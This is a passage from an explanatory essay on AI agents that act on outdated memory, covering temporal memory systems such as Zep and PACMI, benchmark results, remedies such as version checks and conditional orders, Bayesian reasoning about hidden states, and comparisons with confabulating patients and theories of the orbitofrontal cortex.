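Zep, a commercial memory service, stores both kinds of date. The company's own paper, *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025), describes how the service keeps the original messages and extracts facts from them. Each fact has four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system marked it as no longer valid. Suppose a user moves house on 1 March and mentions it on 10 March. The old address stopped being true on 1 March, but the system marked it as no longer valid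 only on 10 March. With both dates, the system can later explain why it sent a parcel to the old address on 5 March.

When Zep receives a new fact, a language model compares it with related stored facts. If the model finds a contradiction, Zep ends the old fact's period of validity at the time the new one begins. Zep therefore does some revision on arrival, but it keeps the old fact and passes the dates to the answering model. Cognee, another memory tool, also marks outdated facts as no longer valid without deleting them. Cognee's *Fact Validity* describes a function that lets a program filter them out, so the model does not have to interpret the dates.

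#### What a date can and cannot tell a model

A date lets the model work out how old a record is, and a known end date shows when the record stops being reliable. Models can make mistakes even with simple date arithmetic, so some systems use ordinary code for it. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system whose agent writes a short Python program to calculate with dates before it retrieves anything.

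Most facts have no known end date. Zep's documentation page *Facts* shows a model receiving the fact that a user's account is suspended because a payment failed, with the dates "2024-11-14 02:03:58+00:00 - present". The word "present" means only that Zep has received nothing that ends the suspension. If the user has since paid but Zep hasn't received the update, the entry will look the same, and a model could easily treat it as confirmation that the account is still suspended.

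Start dates can mislead too, because Zep infers them from the text. If a message of 15 May 2025 says that Bob works at Acme, Zep dates the fact from 15 May, although Bob may have worked there for years. Zep warns in its documentation that the dates do not establish that a fact is true. It also announced, in *More accurate fact validity dates*, that soft deadlines would no longer make its system mark a fact as invalid. A deadline often marks only when something might change.

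Even a correct date helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from it, and the models Cheng and colleagues tested often failed to do so.

#### How well systems with dates perform

Rasmussen and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 18.5 percent with Zep on LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. But on STALE, GPT-4o-mini answered only 6.0 percent of the questions correctly with Zep, fewer than without a memory system. Chao and colleagues note that contradictions are explicit in LongMemEval but only implied in STALE, which may explain much of the difference. Zep can mark an old fact as outdated only if its model detects that a new one contradicts it.

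*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports a separate test of Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, on 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti passed 24 percent of the cases that depended on a time qualifier, its best result, and 13 percent of those in which a new statement replaced an old one in different words. Some of these failures are due to the test's format, because many cases check for the original wording and Graphiti returns short facts it has composed itself.

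Retrieval may be another weak point. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it searches its memory. The paper proposes a competing system, so its criticism may be biased, but the problem is real for any such design because accurate dates are of little use if the search returns only the old fact.

#### Questioning the premise

A system can also tell the model to question the user's assumptions. Before answering, PACMI runs a separate check in which a language model compares the question with the facts PACMI has marked as superseded or active. If the question relies on a superseded fact, PACMI adds both that fact and the current one to the prompt.

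With this check, PACMI correctly answered 97 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions, up from 50 without it. The check flagged all 100 of these questions and none of the other 200. But the outdated assumptions were easy to detect, because each question directly assumed the old value and PACMI had already sorted the facts into old and current ones.

The check requires an extra model call for each question, so PACMI made 400 auxiliary calls in the test, while comparable systems made 100. Wang and colleagues point out that the extra calls matter little for a system that updates its memory often but rarely answers questions. An assistant that answers many questions could save money by running the check only when it retrieves a record that is no longer active.

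General warnings, like the reminders that Cheng and colleagues tried, seem to help less. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for models with faulty memories. The improved prompt recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and did so by instructing the models to distrust their memory. A model that treats every record as unreliable loses the benefit of those that are still correct, whereas PACMI's check identifies the fact that has changed.

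### Looking again before acting

If information never reached the agent, better revision or judgement of its memory can't supply it, so the agent has to go back to the source. It can treat its note "free shipping from 100" as a reminder that the threshold is in the configuration file, and read the file when it needs the number.

Notices and reminders alone helped agents only modestly in the file and clinic tests, so it seems safer for the program to fetch the current value and show it to the model than to let the model decide whether to fetch it.

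For files, the program can make a check part of every edit:

1. When the agent reads a file, the program records its version, for example as a short code calculated from the contents.
2. When the agent tries to save a change, the program calculates the code again from the file as it is now.
3. If the codes match, the program saves the change. If not, it refuses the edit and returns the current contents.

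In the online shop, the program would reject the agent's edit and show the agent the owner's new threshold of 50, even if the agent didn't suspect that anything had changed. Programmers have long used the same method, called *optimistic concurrency control*, to stop people from overwriting one another's changes in databases.

An editing tool that searches for an exact passage does only part of this check, because it misses changes elsewhere in the file. Suppose the owner leaves the threshold alone but adds a line that turns off free shipping. The passage still matches, so the agent edits a rule that no longer has any effect. Comparing the whole file would catch this, but would also block an edit if someone had only corrected a spelling mistake.

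A version check on saving also doesn't help when an agent only answers questions. If a customer asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent can give the wrong answer from its old copy without trying to save the file. To prevent that, the program has to read the file again before the agent answers.

#### Expiry times

Reading everything again before every answer can be slow and expensive, so many programs keep a copy for a limited time and then fetch a new one. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) shows why a stored answer needs a time limit. If an engineer asks for the status of a work order today and again tomorrow, the two questions are identical, but the order may have been closed in between. A program that reuses answers whenever the question matches cannot detect that change. The same problem affects questions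 about "last week", which refers to different days depending on when someone asks.

An expiry time reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the program discarded the grinder's price after 9.6 hours, when a 5-dollar check becomes worth its cost, the price would still have a one in eight chance of being wrong just before it expired. The same expiry time also applies to every record of one kind, so it will sometimes force a check on a price that the supplier has guaranteed for a month.

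#### The gap between check and action

Even a fresh check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it, which programmers call the *time of check to time of use* problem. If the agent looks up the grinder's price at 10:00 and sells at 10:02, the supplier may have raised the price at 10:01. If the price changes once every 72 hours on average, the chance of a change in those two minutes is only about 1 in 2,160. The risk is much higher for a share price, or for a file that somebody is editing at that moment.

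The reliable solution is to combine the check and the action in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The version check on a file works only if nobody else can save the file between the comparison and the agent's save, so the program has to lock the file until both are done. For a purchase, the agent can send an order that is valid only at 200 dollars or less, and the supplier's system checks the price and accepts or refuses the order in one step.

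The conditional order protects the shop from paying more than it expected, but not from a promise it has already made to a customer. The agent would need to place the order before it confirms the sale, or tell the customer that the quote is provisional. A temporary price guarantee from the supplier also solves this problem, as long as the agent remembers when the guarantee ends.

Some actions cannot be made conditional on an earlier check still holding. An agent about to delete an old database can check that nobody is using it, but a colleague might switch back to it a second later. It would be better to make the database unavailable for a week before deleting it, so that anyone who still needs it has time to object.

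### One price under each remedy

The table applies each remedy to the grinder. The supplier had raised its price from 160 dollars to 200, but the agent sold it for 190, adding its usual 30 dollars to the old price. In the first case, the supplier had not announced the increase. In the second, the agent had stored the supplier's email about a 25 percent increase for kitchen appliances.

| Remedy | Unannounced rise | Email received but not used |
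|---|---|---|
| Revise on arrival | Nothing arrives, so the note still says 160 and the agent charges 190. | If the system connects the email with the grinder, it marks the old price as outdated and the agent can charge 230. |
| Judge at use | The date shows that the price is a day old. The agent has a reason to check it but cannot work out the new price. | If the search returns both the note and the email, the model can work out the new price and charge 230. |
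| Look again | The agent finds a price of 200 and charges 230. | The agent finds a price of 200 and charges 230, even if it overlooks the email. |

Only looking again can reveal the unannounced price rise. Dates help indirectly, by giving the agent a reason to look. They would help more if the agent had also stored when the supplier's guarantee ended, because it would then know that the price could have changed since Monday evening.

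All three remedies can work for the email, but they correct different things. Looking up the price before a sale would not make the agent reconsider its decision to feature the grinder on the front page as cheaper than its rivals. PACMI could follow the links from the old price to that decision, if the agent had recorded them. But it would demote the decision even if the rivals charge 250 dollars, in which case the grinder is still the cheapest and belongs on the front page.

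Looking again can even mislead the agent when the evidence concerns the future. Suppose the email says the increase takes effect on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening the agent looks up the supplier's price, finds 160 dollars and sells the grinder for 190. If it orders from the supplier on Wednesday morning, it pays 200. The price it looked up was accurate at the time, so it could have avoided the loss only by using the email.

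The shop's agent can check a web page, but no web page lists how the cyclist gets to work. His assistant can look again only by asking him, and he has already told it about his leg. For facts like these, the assistant depends mainly on how well it revises its memory and uses what it has been given.

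## How far the comparison between patients and agents holds

The cyclist had told his assistant about his broken leg, and the man in Bern could see that the view was not of Bordeaux. The assistant and the man both had evidence of a change, but it did not affect either of them as it should have. The agents resemble the patients most closely in this respect, though many of the agents' errors do not share this feature.

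Confabulating patients and AI agents with stale memory both act on information that was usually true once. So does a healthy person who drives to a shop that closed last week, so these two similarities are little help in identifying the cause of an error.

### Where the likeness ends

An agent facing an unannounced change is in the same position as that driver. The psychiatrist, by contrast, was surrounded by evidence that she was a patient, so she is comparable only to agents that have received evidence of a change and failed to use it.

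Even those agents can be easier to correct than patients. Claude Opus 5 nearly always used the new location of a clinic appointment once the booking site displayed it. A written date can also give an agent a reason to check, although timestamps alone made the models Cheng and colleagues tested only slightly better at deciding when to check. Contradicting a confabulating patient rarely changes what the patient believes, and the confusion can last for months.

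What the patients say also tends to match how they act. The man in Bern insisted that he was in Bordeaux, and disorientation is part of the definition of his condition. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a belief was outdated when asked about it directly in the STALE benchmark, but went along with requests that assumed the belief was still true. A patient with the same pattern would correctly say that she had retired, but still get up to see her patients.

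Language models have no known counterpart of the early orbitofrontal signal. The nearest finding is a link between correct answers and attention to newer evidence in two Qwen models, but using new evidence is different from ruling out an old memory. The patients lost an ability that healthy people have, and most regain it, whereas a model may never have had it.

### Belief about something that is out of sight

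Probability can make the comparison more exact. Suppose an agent saw on Monday that a customer had not paid an invoice, and there is a 0.3 chance that the customer has paid by Friday. If the customer has paid, a receipt appears in the agent's inbox with probability 0.9. A receipt could still appear without payment, with probability 0.05, perhaps because someone filed it under the wrong number.

Whether the customer has paid is a *hidden state*, which the agent can't observe directly and has to infer from signs. Chao and colleagues think assistants should treat their users' circumstances the same way, taking each message as partial and noisy evidence about them and keeping track of them instead of just storing the messages.

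The agent has to do two things. It first allows for change since Monday, which raises its belief that the customer has paid from 0 to 0.3. When the receipt arrives, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(paid | receipt) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89.

The agent can go wrong at either step. If it ignores the receipt, its belief stays at 0.3. If it assumes that nothing can have changed, its belief starts at 0. The top of the fraction is then 0 × 0.9, so the belief stays at 0 whatever evidence arrives.

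The agent may also reread Monday's note and mistake it for a new look at the account. Suppose a new look shows "unpaid" with probability 0.98 if the customer has not paid and 0.02 if the customer has. Counting the note as new evidence would lower the agent's belief that the customer has paid from 0.89 to 0.14, although the agent has learned nothing.

| What happens | Belief that the customer has paid | Correct? |
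|---|---|---|
| The agent has no access to the inbox. | 0.30 | yes |
| It looks for a receipt and finds none. | 0.04 | yes |
| It finds a receipt and weighs it properly. | 0.89 | yes |
| It receives a receipt but ignores it. | 0.30 | no |
| It assumes that nothing can have changed. | 0 | no |
| It weighs the receipt, then counts the old note as a new look. | 0.14 | no |

#### Which error fits the patients

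The patients did not simply ignore the evidence. The man in Bern admitted that the view was wrong, and when the lawyer read "chief physician" on Schnider's badge, she revised her story to make him a colleague instead of a judge.

Her reasoning looks more like that of someone who assigns the truth zero probability. Suppose she starts out certain that she is in court, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the man with her is a judge and a 10 percent chance that he is a colleague. If the probability of seeing the badge is 0.05 for a colleague and 0.001 for a judge, Bayes' rule makes her about 85 percent sure that he is a colleague, but she remains certain that she is in court because she gave every alternative zero probability.

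Suppose she had given a 1 percent chance to being in a hospital, taking that percentage point from the probability she gave the judge. If a doctor in a hospital wears such a badge with probability 0.9, her belief that she is in a hospital would rise to about 60 percent. The badge could therefore have led her to the truth only if her initial probability was above zero, however small.

However, a fixed zero does not explain why disoriented patients sometimes answer correctly in one interview and wrongly in the next. The lawyer also changed her mind about where she was, from work to a skiing trip to a badminton game and back. These changes fit better with the idea that patients count an old memory as new evidence. Whenever she remembered court, the memory would seem to confirm that she was in court, and a memory of skiing would do the same for the skiing trip.

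This is also closest to Schnider's account, in which a memory feels current unless the brain marks it otherwise. Unlike a fixed zero, it predicts that strong evidence should sometimes persuade a patient briefly, until the old memory returns. Case reports rarely record how belief changes from minute to minute, so they can't settle which explanation is right. Bayes' rule describes only what a patient should conclude, and a brain could make the same error without calculating any probabilities.

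#### Which error fits the agents

An agent that hasn't been told of a change should put the chance that the customer has paid at 0.3, and that belief is not an error even if the customer has paid. The agent errs if it acts as if the chance were 0.

An agent's action alone may not show whether it has any doubt that a customer still owes money. Suppose reminding a customer who has paid costs the shop 10 dollars in goodwill, and failing to remind one who hasn't paid costs 5. If the agent puts the probability that the customer has paid at 0.3, a reminder costs 3 dollars on average and staying silent costs 3.50, so the agent should send the reminder. It should also send it if it puts the probability at 0. We can tell the two beliefs apart only by the agent's willingness to check, because a check that settles the matter is worth up to 3 dollars at 0.3 and nothing at 0.

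In the clinic tasks, Opus 5 almost never checked whether the location had changed, as if a change were impossible. Yet it accepted the new location once the site displayed it, which it would not have done if it had assigned zero probability to a change. It may have underestimated the chance of a change or failed to work out the value of checking, and neither error resembles the patients' fixed conviction.

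GPT-4o-mini fits the example of the ignored receipt better. On STALE's false-premise questions, it accepted nearly every outdated assumption, even when its memory system had retrieved the new evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a different problem, a gap between recognizing a change and acting on it. It resembles an agent that correctly puts the chance of payment at 0.89 when asked, but sends the reminder anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability the agent should assign, but doesn't ensure that the agent uses it when deciding what to do.

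Gemini 3's dismissal of news from 2025 as fabricated is perhaps the closest case to the patients. If a fake article is as likely in 2024 as a real one is in 2025, seeing the article should not change anyone's belief about the year. The model could therefore weigh the evidence and still dismiss it, much as the lawyer fitted the badge into her story. But the model accepted the date once it had access to current information, whereas the patients confabulated despite already having plenty of it.

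### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map of hidden states

Hidden states also feature in a theory of the orbitofrontal cortex, the brain area that Schnider thinks is damaged. Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014) propose in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* that this area represents a person's or animal's current position in a task, called the *task state*. A task state contains whatever matters for the next decision, including things out of sight.

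*A State Representation for Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Schuck, Wilson and Niv, 2018) gives the example of waiting for a cab. The cab may be on its way, or the company may have forgotten the request. The person waiting sees the same thing in either case, so they have to use other information, such as how long ago they called.

According to the theory, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex merges states that look alike but leaves some knowledge of the task intact. In one experiment, monkeys got a reward only if they chose the option they had not chosen last time. The two options looked the same on every trial, so a monkey had to remember its last choice. Healthy monkeys reached about 90 percent correct, while monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. In another study, however, monkeys with such damage learned the task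 when there was no delay between choices.

The theory also explains slow extinction. Wilson and colleagues simulated monkeys that had learned to press a lever for food. In the model of a healthy monkey, the first press without food moves it into a different state, "the last press went unrewarded", in which pressing has never been worth much. It soon stops. The model of a damaged monkey has only one state, so it has to unlearn the value of pressing little by little:

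new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value).

Wilson and colleagues set the learning rate *α* to 0.03 in most of their simulations and gave an unrewarded press a reward of −0.2 to represent the effort. If pressing starts with a value of 1, its value falls below zero after 59 unrewarded presses.

#### What the theory implies for confabulation

In *The State of the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Sharpe, Wikenheiser and colleagues (2015) describe something similar to confabulation, although neither they nor Wilson and colleagues discuss confabulation itself. A soldier home from a war has to tell a civilian street from a similar one in the war zone, and doing so may depend largely on an internal belief about where he is. Sharpe, Wikenheiser and colleagues suggest that even a brief failure to maintain this belief could contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder.

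The theory fits the repeated recognition task well, because the pictures look the same in both runs. If the two runs merge into a single state, "yes" is the right answer to every familiar picture within that state. The psychiatrist's case fits too, since the clinic where she was a patient probably looked much like one where she might have worked.

The man in Bern is harder to explain, because he kept his belief despite the view. Under the theory, people with orbitofrontal damage should still distinguish states that look different and, if anything, should depend more than other people on what they can see.

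*Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex compares sensory input with stored task states. The brain then reuses a state that matches, or creates a new one if none does. A patient whose brain accepted poor matches might keep reusing "at work" or "in Bordeaux" when the situation called for a new state. The proposal concerns normal learning, so applying it to confabulation is an extrapolation.

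Some evidence suggests that the human orbitofrontal cortex represents hidden states. Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, scanned people as they judged the age of either a face or a house in overlaid pictures. Participants had to remember the previous trial to know which to judge. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex carried all the hidden information they needed, but not irrelevant information from two trials back. The representation also deteriorated before errors, a link between signal and mistake of a kind that recordings of the recognition task have not shown.

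The evidence does not settle whether this is Schnider's filter. Schnider places the filter in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, while Wilson and colleagues think their theory probably applies more to the lateral part than the medial. The scanning study favours a medial role. Both accounts rely on Butter's 1969 study of monkeys, so they agree about extinction partly because they use the same data.

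The theory explains why the shop agent might confuse an edited file with an unedited one before any evidence of the edit arrives. The agent's context is then the same in both cases, so no repair to the model could help it tell them apart. Once the owner's edit is in the context, the two cases look different, and the theory no longer explains why an agent would confuse them.

### What each clinical account would mean for an agent

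If agents lacked an *exclusion signal*, they would retrieve an old record accurately, and might even say when they wrote it, but would still treat it as current. Their errors should therefore be mainly outdated content. A program outside the model could supply the signal by marking or blocking old records before the model answers, as CUPMEM and PACMI do. Success with this method would not show that the model lacks the signal, because removing misleading text can help with many kinds of fault.

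*Poor checking* should also cause mistakes about things that have no date, such as which of two stories a detail belongs to, because the agent accepts the first answer that comes up. The agent should do better when something prompts it to check, which fits Gemini's results on STALE and the success of PACMI's premise check.

*Lost source information* is the easiest of these faults to find in an agent, because a log records what its notes left out, such as the supplier's guarantee on the coffee grinder's price. Supplying source information in the form of timestamps did not solve the problem in Cheng and colleagues' test, so many models also have difficulty using such information when they have it.

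An agent could have all three faults, and different agents could have different ones. The tests so far mostly show that a remedy raises a score, which is weak evidence about the cause. Two tests from clinical research could distinguish the causes better.

### A repeated recognition task for agents

The agent would do the same task as the patients, receiving the items one at a time. Invented words or meaningless designs would be best, because the model's training data may include a great deal about kites and horses.

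The test should have one version in which both runs stay in the context window and another in which the agent has to rely on stored notes from the first run. Wang and Sun came close to the first version in their interference tests, but they asked for the latest value in a category, not whether an item belonged to the current run.

Some models do worse simply because the text is longer, so a control group of agents should do a first run with entirely different items. If their false positives in run 2 rise just as much, old memories are not the cause. Researchers should also check hits, because the lawyer's high TCC score came mostly from missed repetitions.

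Researchers should take further precautions against the task's known weaknesses. An agent can pass simply because its notes from run 1 never reach the model, so they should confirm from the log that the old items were available. The instructions should also state that correct recognitions count, in case the agent is as wary of run 2 as one of Schnider's patients was.

The three accounts predict different patterns when the false positives do rise:

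| Suspected fault | Effect of labelling each item with its run | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing exclusion signal | Little improvement | The agent can name an item's run when asked, but still counts items from run 1. |
| Poor checking | Little improvement unless the agent also receives an instruction to check each "yes" | It also accepts new items in run 1 that closely resemble earlier ones. |
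| Lost source information | Large improvement | Without labels, it cannot say which run an item came from. |

Researchers can also switch off parts of a model and repeat the test, which they cannot do with a patient. If disabling one component made false positives rise in run 2 but left hits and run 1 unchanged, that component would be a candidate for the missing counterpart of the filter. The effect would have to appear with several kinds of material, since a component might matter only for a particular list format.

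### Does an agent give up an expectation that keeps failing?

The other test would look for a failure of extinction. Suppose an agent has learned that a courier collects parcels every day at four, and it gets them ready each afternoon. Then the courier stops coming, and nobody tells the agent that the arrangement has ended.

An agent should neither abandon the arrangement after one missed collection nor keep it forever. Suppose it starts out 90 percent sure that the arrangement still holds, and that a courier with a valid arrangement misses one day in ten. Its confidence should fall to 47 percent after one missed collection, 8 percent after two, and 1 percent after three. An agent that was still preparing parcels for the courier after ten missed collections would be failing to use very strong evidence.

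An agent that kept preparing parcels after missed collections would look like the psychiatrist who kept expecting her patients, but the cause might be much simpler. If the agent starts every day from the same old note and has no record of the missed collections, it will keep preparing parcels indefinitely. Memory loss alone doesn't explain the confabulating patients' difficulty, because they had more trouble switching in the two-face task than other amnesic patients did. A fair test of an agent must therefore include the missed collections in its context.

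The agent should also first learn the original arrangement normally, as the patients learned which face to choose. *ScrambleToolBench* would come close to such a test if it counted only the outdated commands that an agent repeats after seeing them fail.

An agent's behavior after it gives up is also informative but easy to misread. Healthy animals often start responding again after days or weeks, an effect known as *spontaneous recovery*. Wilson and colleagues explain that the healthy brain keeps the old association and learns the new situation as a separate state. As time passes, the animal becomes unsure which state it is in. Their model predicts no recovery in an animal with orbitofrontal damage, because that animal has overwritten the old association.

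So if an agent prepares for the courier again a month later, that alone does not show that it resembles the model of a damaged brain. The number of failures before it first gives up is the better measure. The lawyer's return to her court cases after weeks of other beliefs is also hard to explain with the overwriting model, though nobody knows whether she had unlearned the old belief or just stopped thinking about it.

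### Is "confabulation" the right word for a model's errors?

Many people call the errors of language models confabulations, but they usually mean invented content, not stale records. The usual term is "hallucination", and the argument for replacing it is that a hallucination is a false perception. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes a letter in which Thornton uses "confabulation" for made-up but logical statements, such as citations of papers that do not exist. In reply, Brender agreed that "hallucination" is stigmatizing and that people should stop using it for AI.

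Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, discuss two other supporters of the word "confabulation". The journalist Benj Edwards argued in 2023 that chatbots fill gaps with plausible words much as a confabulating person fills gaps in memory. The psychologist Gregg Henriques stressed that chatbots and confabulating people both produce false content without meaning to deceive. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) also use the word in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, where they defend such output as a potential resource.

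The argument from gap-filling does not apply to these patients, since some of them did not make up answers to Schnider's fake questions. An invented citation is more like a false answer in conversation than like a patient leaving the hospital to go to work. The lack of intent to deceive is also a weak similarity, because it is true of every honest mistake.

Pantsar and Fabry reject the word "confabulation" for chatbots altogether. They argue that a metaphor fails if its source is unclear or too different from what it is supposed to explain, and that this one has both faults. The source is unclear because researchers use "confabulation" for several different things. It is too different because people who confabulate about their past seem to remember an event they experienced, whereas a chatbot has no such experiences. They add that confabulation often helps people make sense of themselves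 in conversation with others, and that there is no evidence that chatbots try to do this.

Specifying the form of confabulation easily answers the first objection. Pantsar and Fabry consider restricting the word to memory, and quote a definition in which the apparent memory is unrelated to any event in the person's past. But that definition would exclude most of Schnider's patients, whose false ideas come from real experiences. It would also exclude stale records, which were correct when written.

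Their point about experience is a stronger objection to calling an agent a confabulator than to comparing how patients and agents use old information. An agent's log of what it read and did can be outdated whether or not the agent experienced anything. The claim about making sense of oneself depends on which account of confabulation is right, and it has little support as an explanation of why patients confuse reality.

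Applying "confabulation" to agents would group together invented citations, false premises and outdated prices, which have different causes and need different remedies. "Temporal context confusion" is more precise for an agent that has evidence of a change but treats an old record as current, as long as the term describes the error and not a mechanism in the brain. It does not fit an agent that nobody has told about the change, because that agent is only uninformed.
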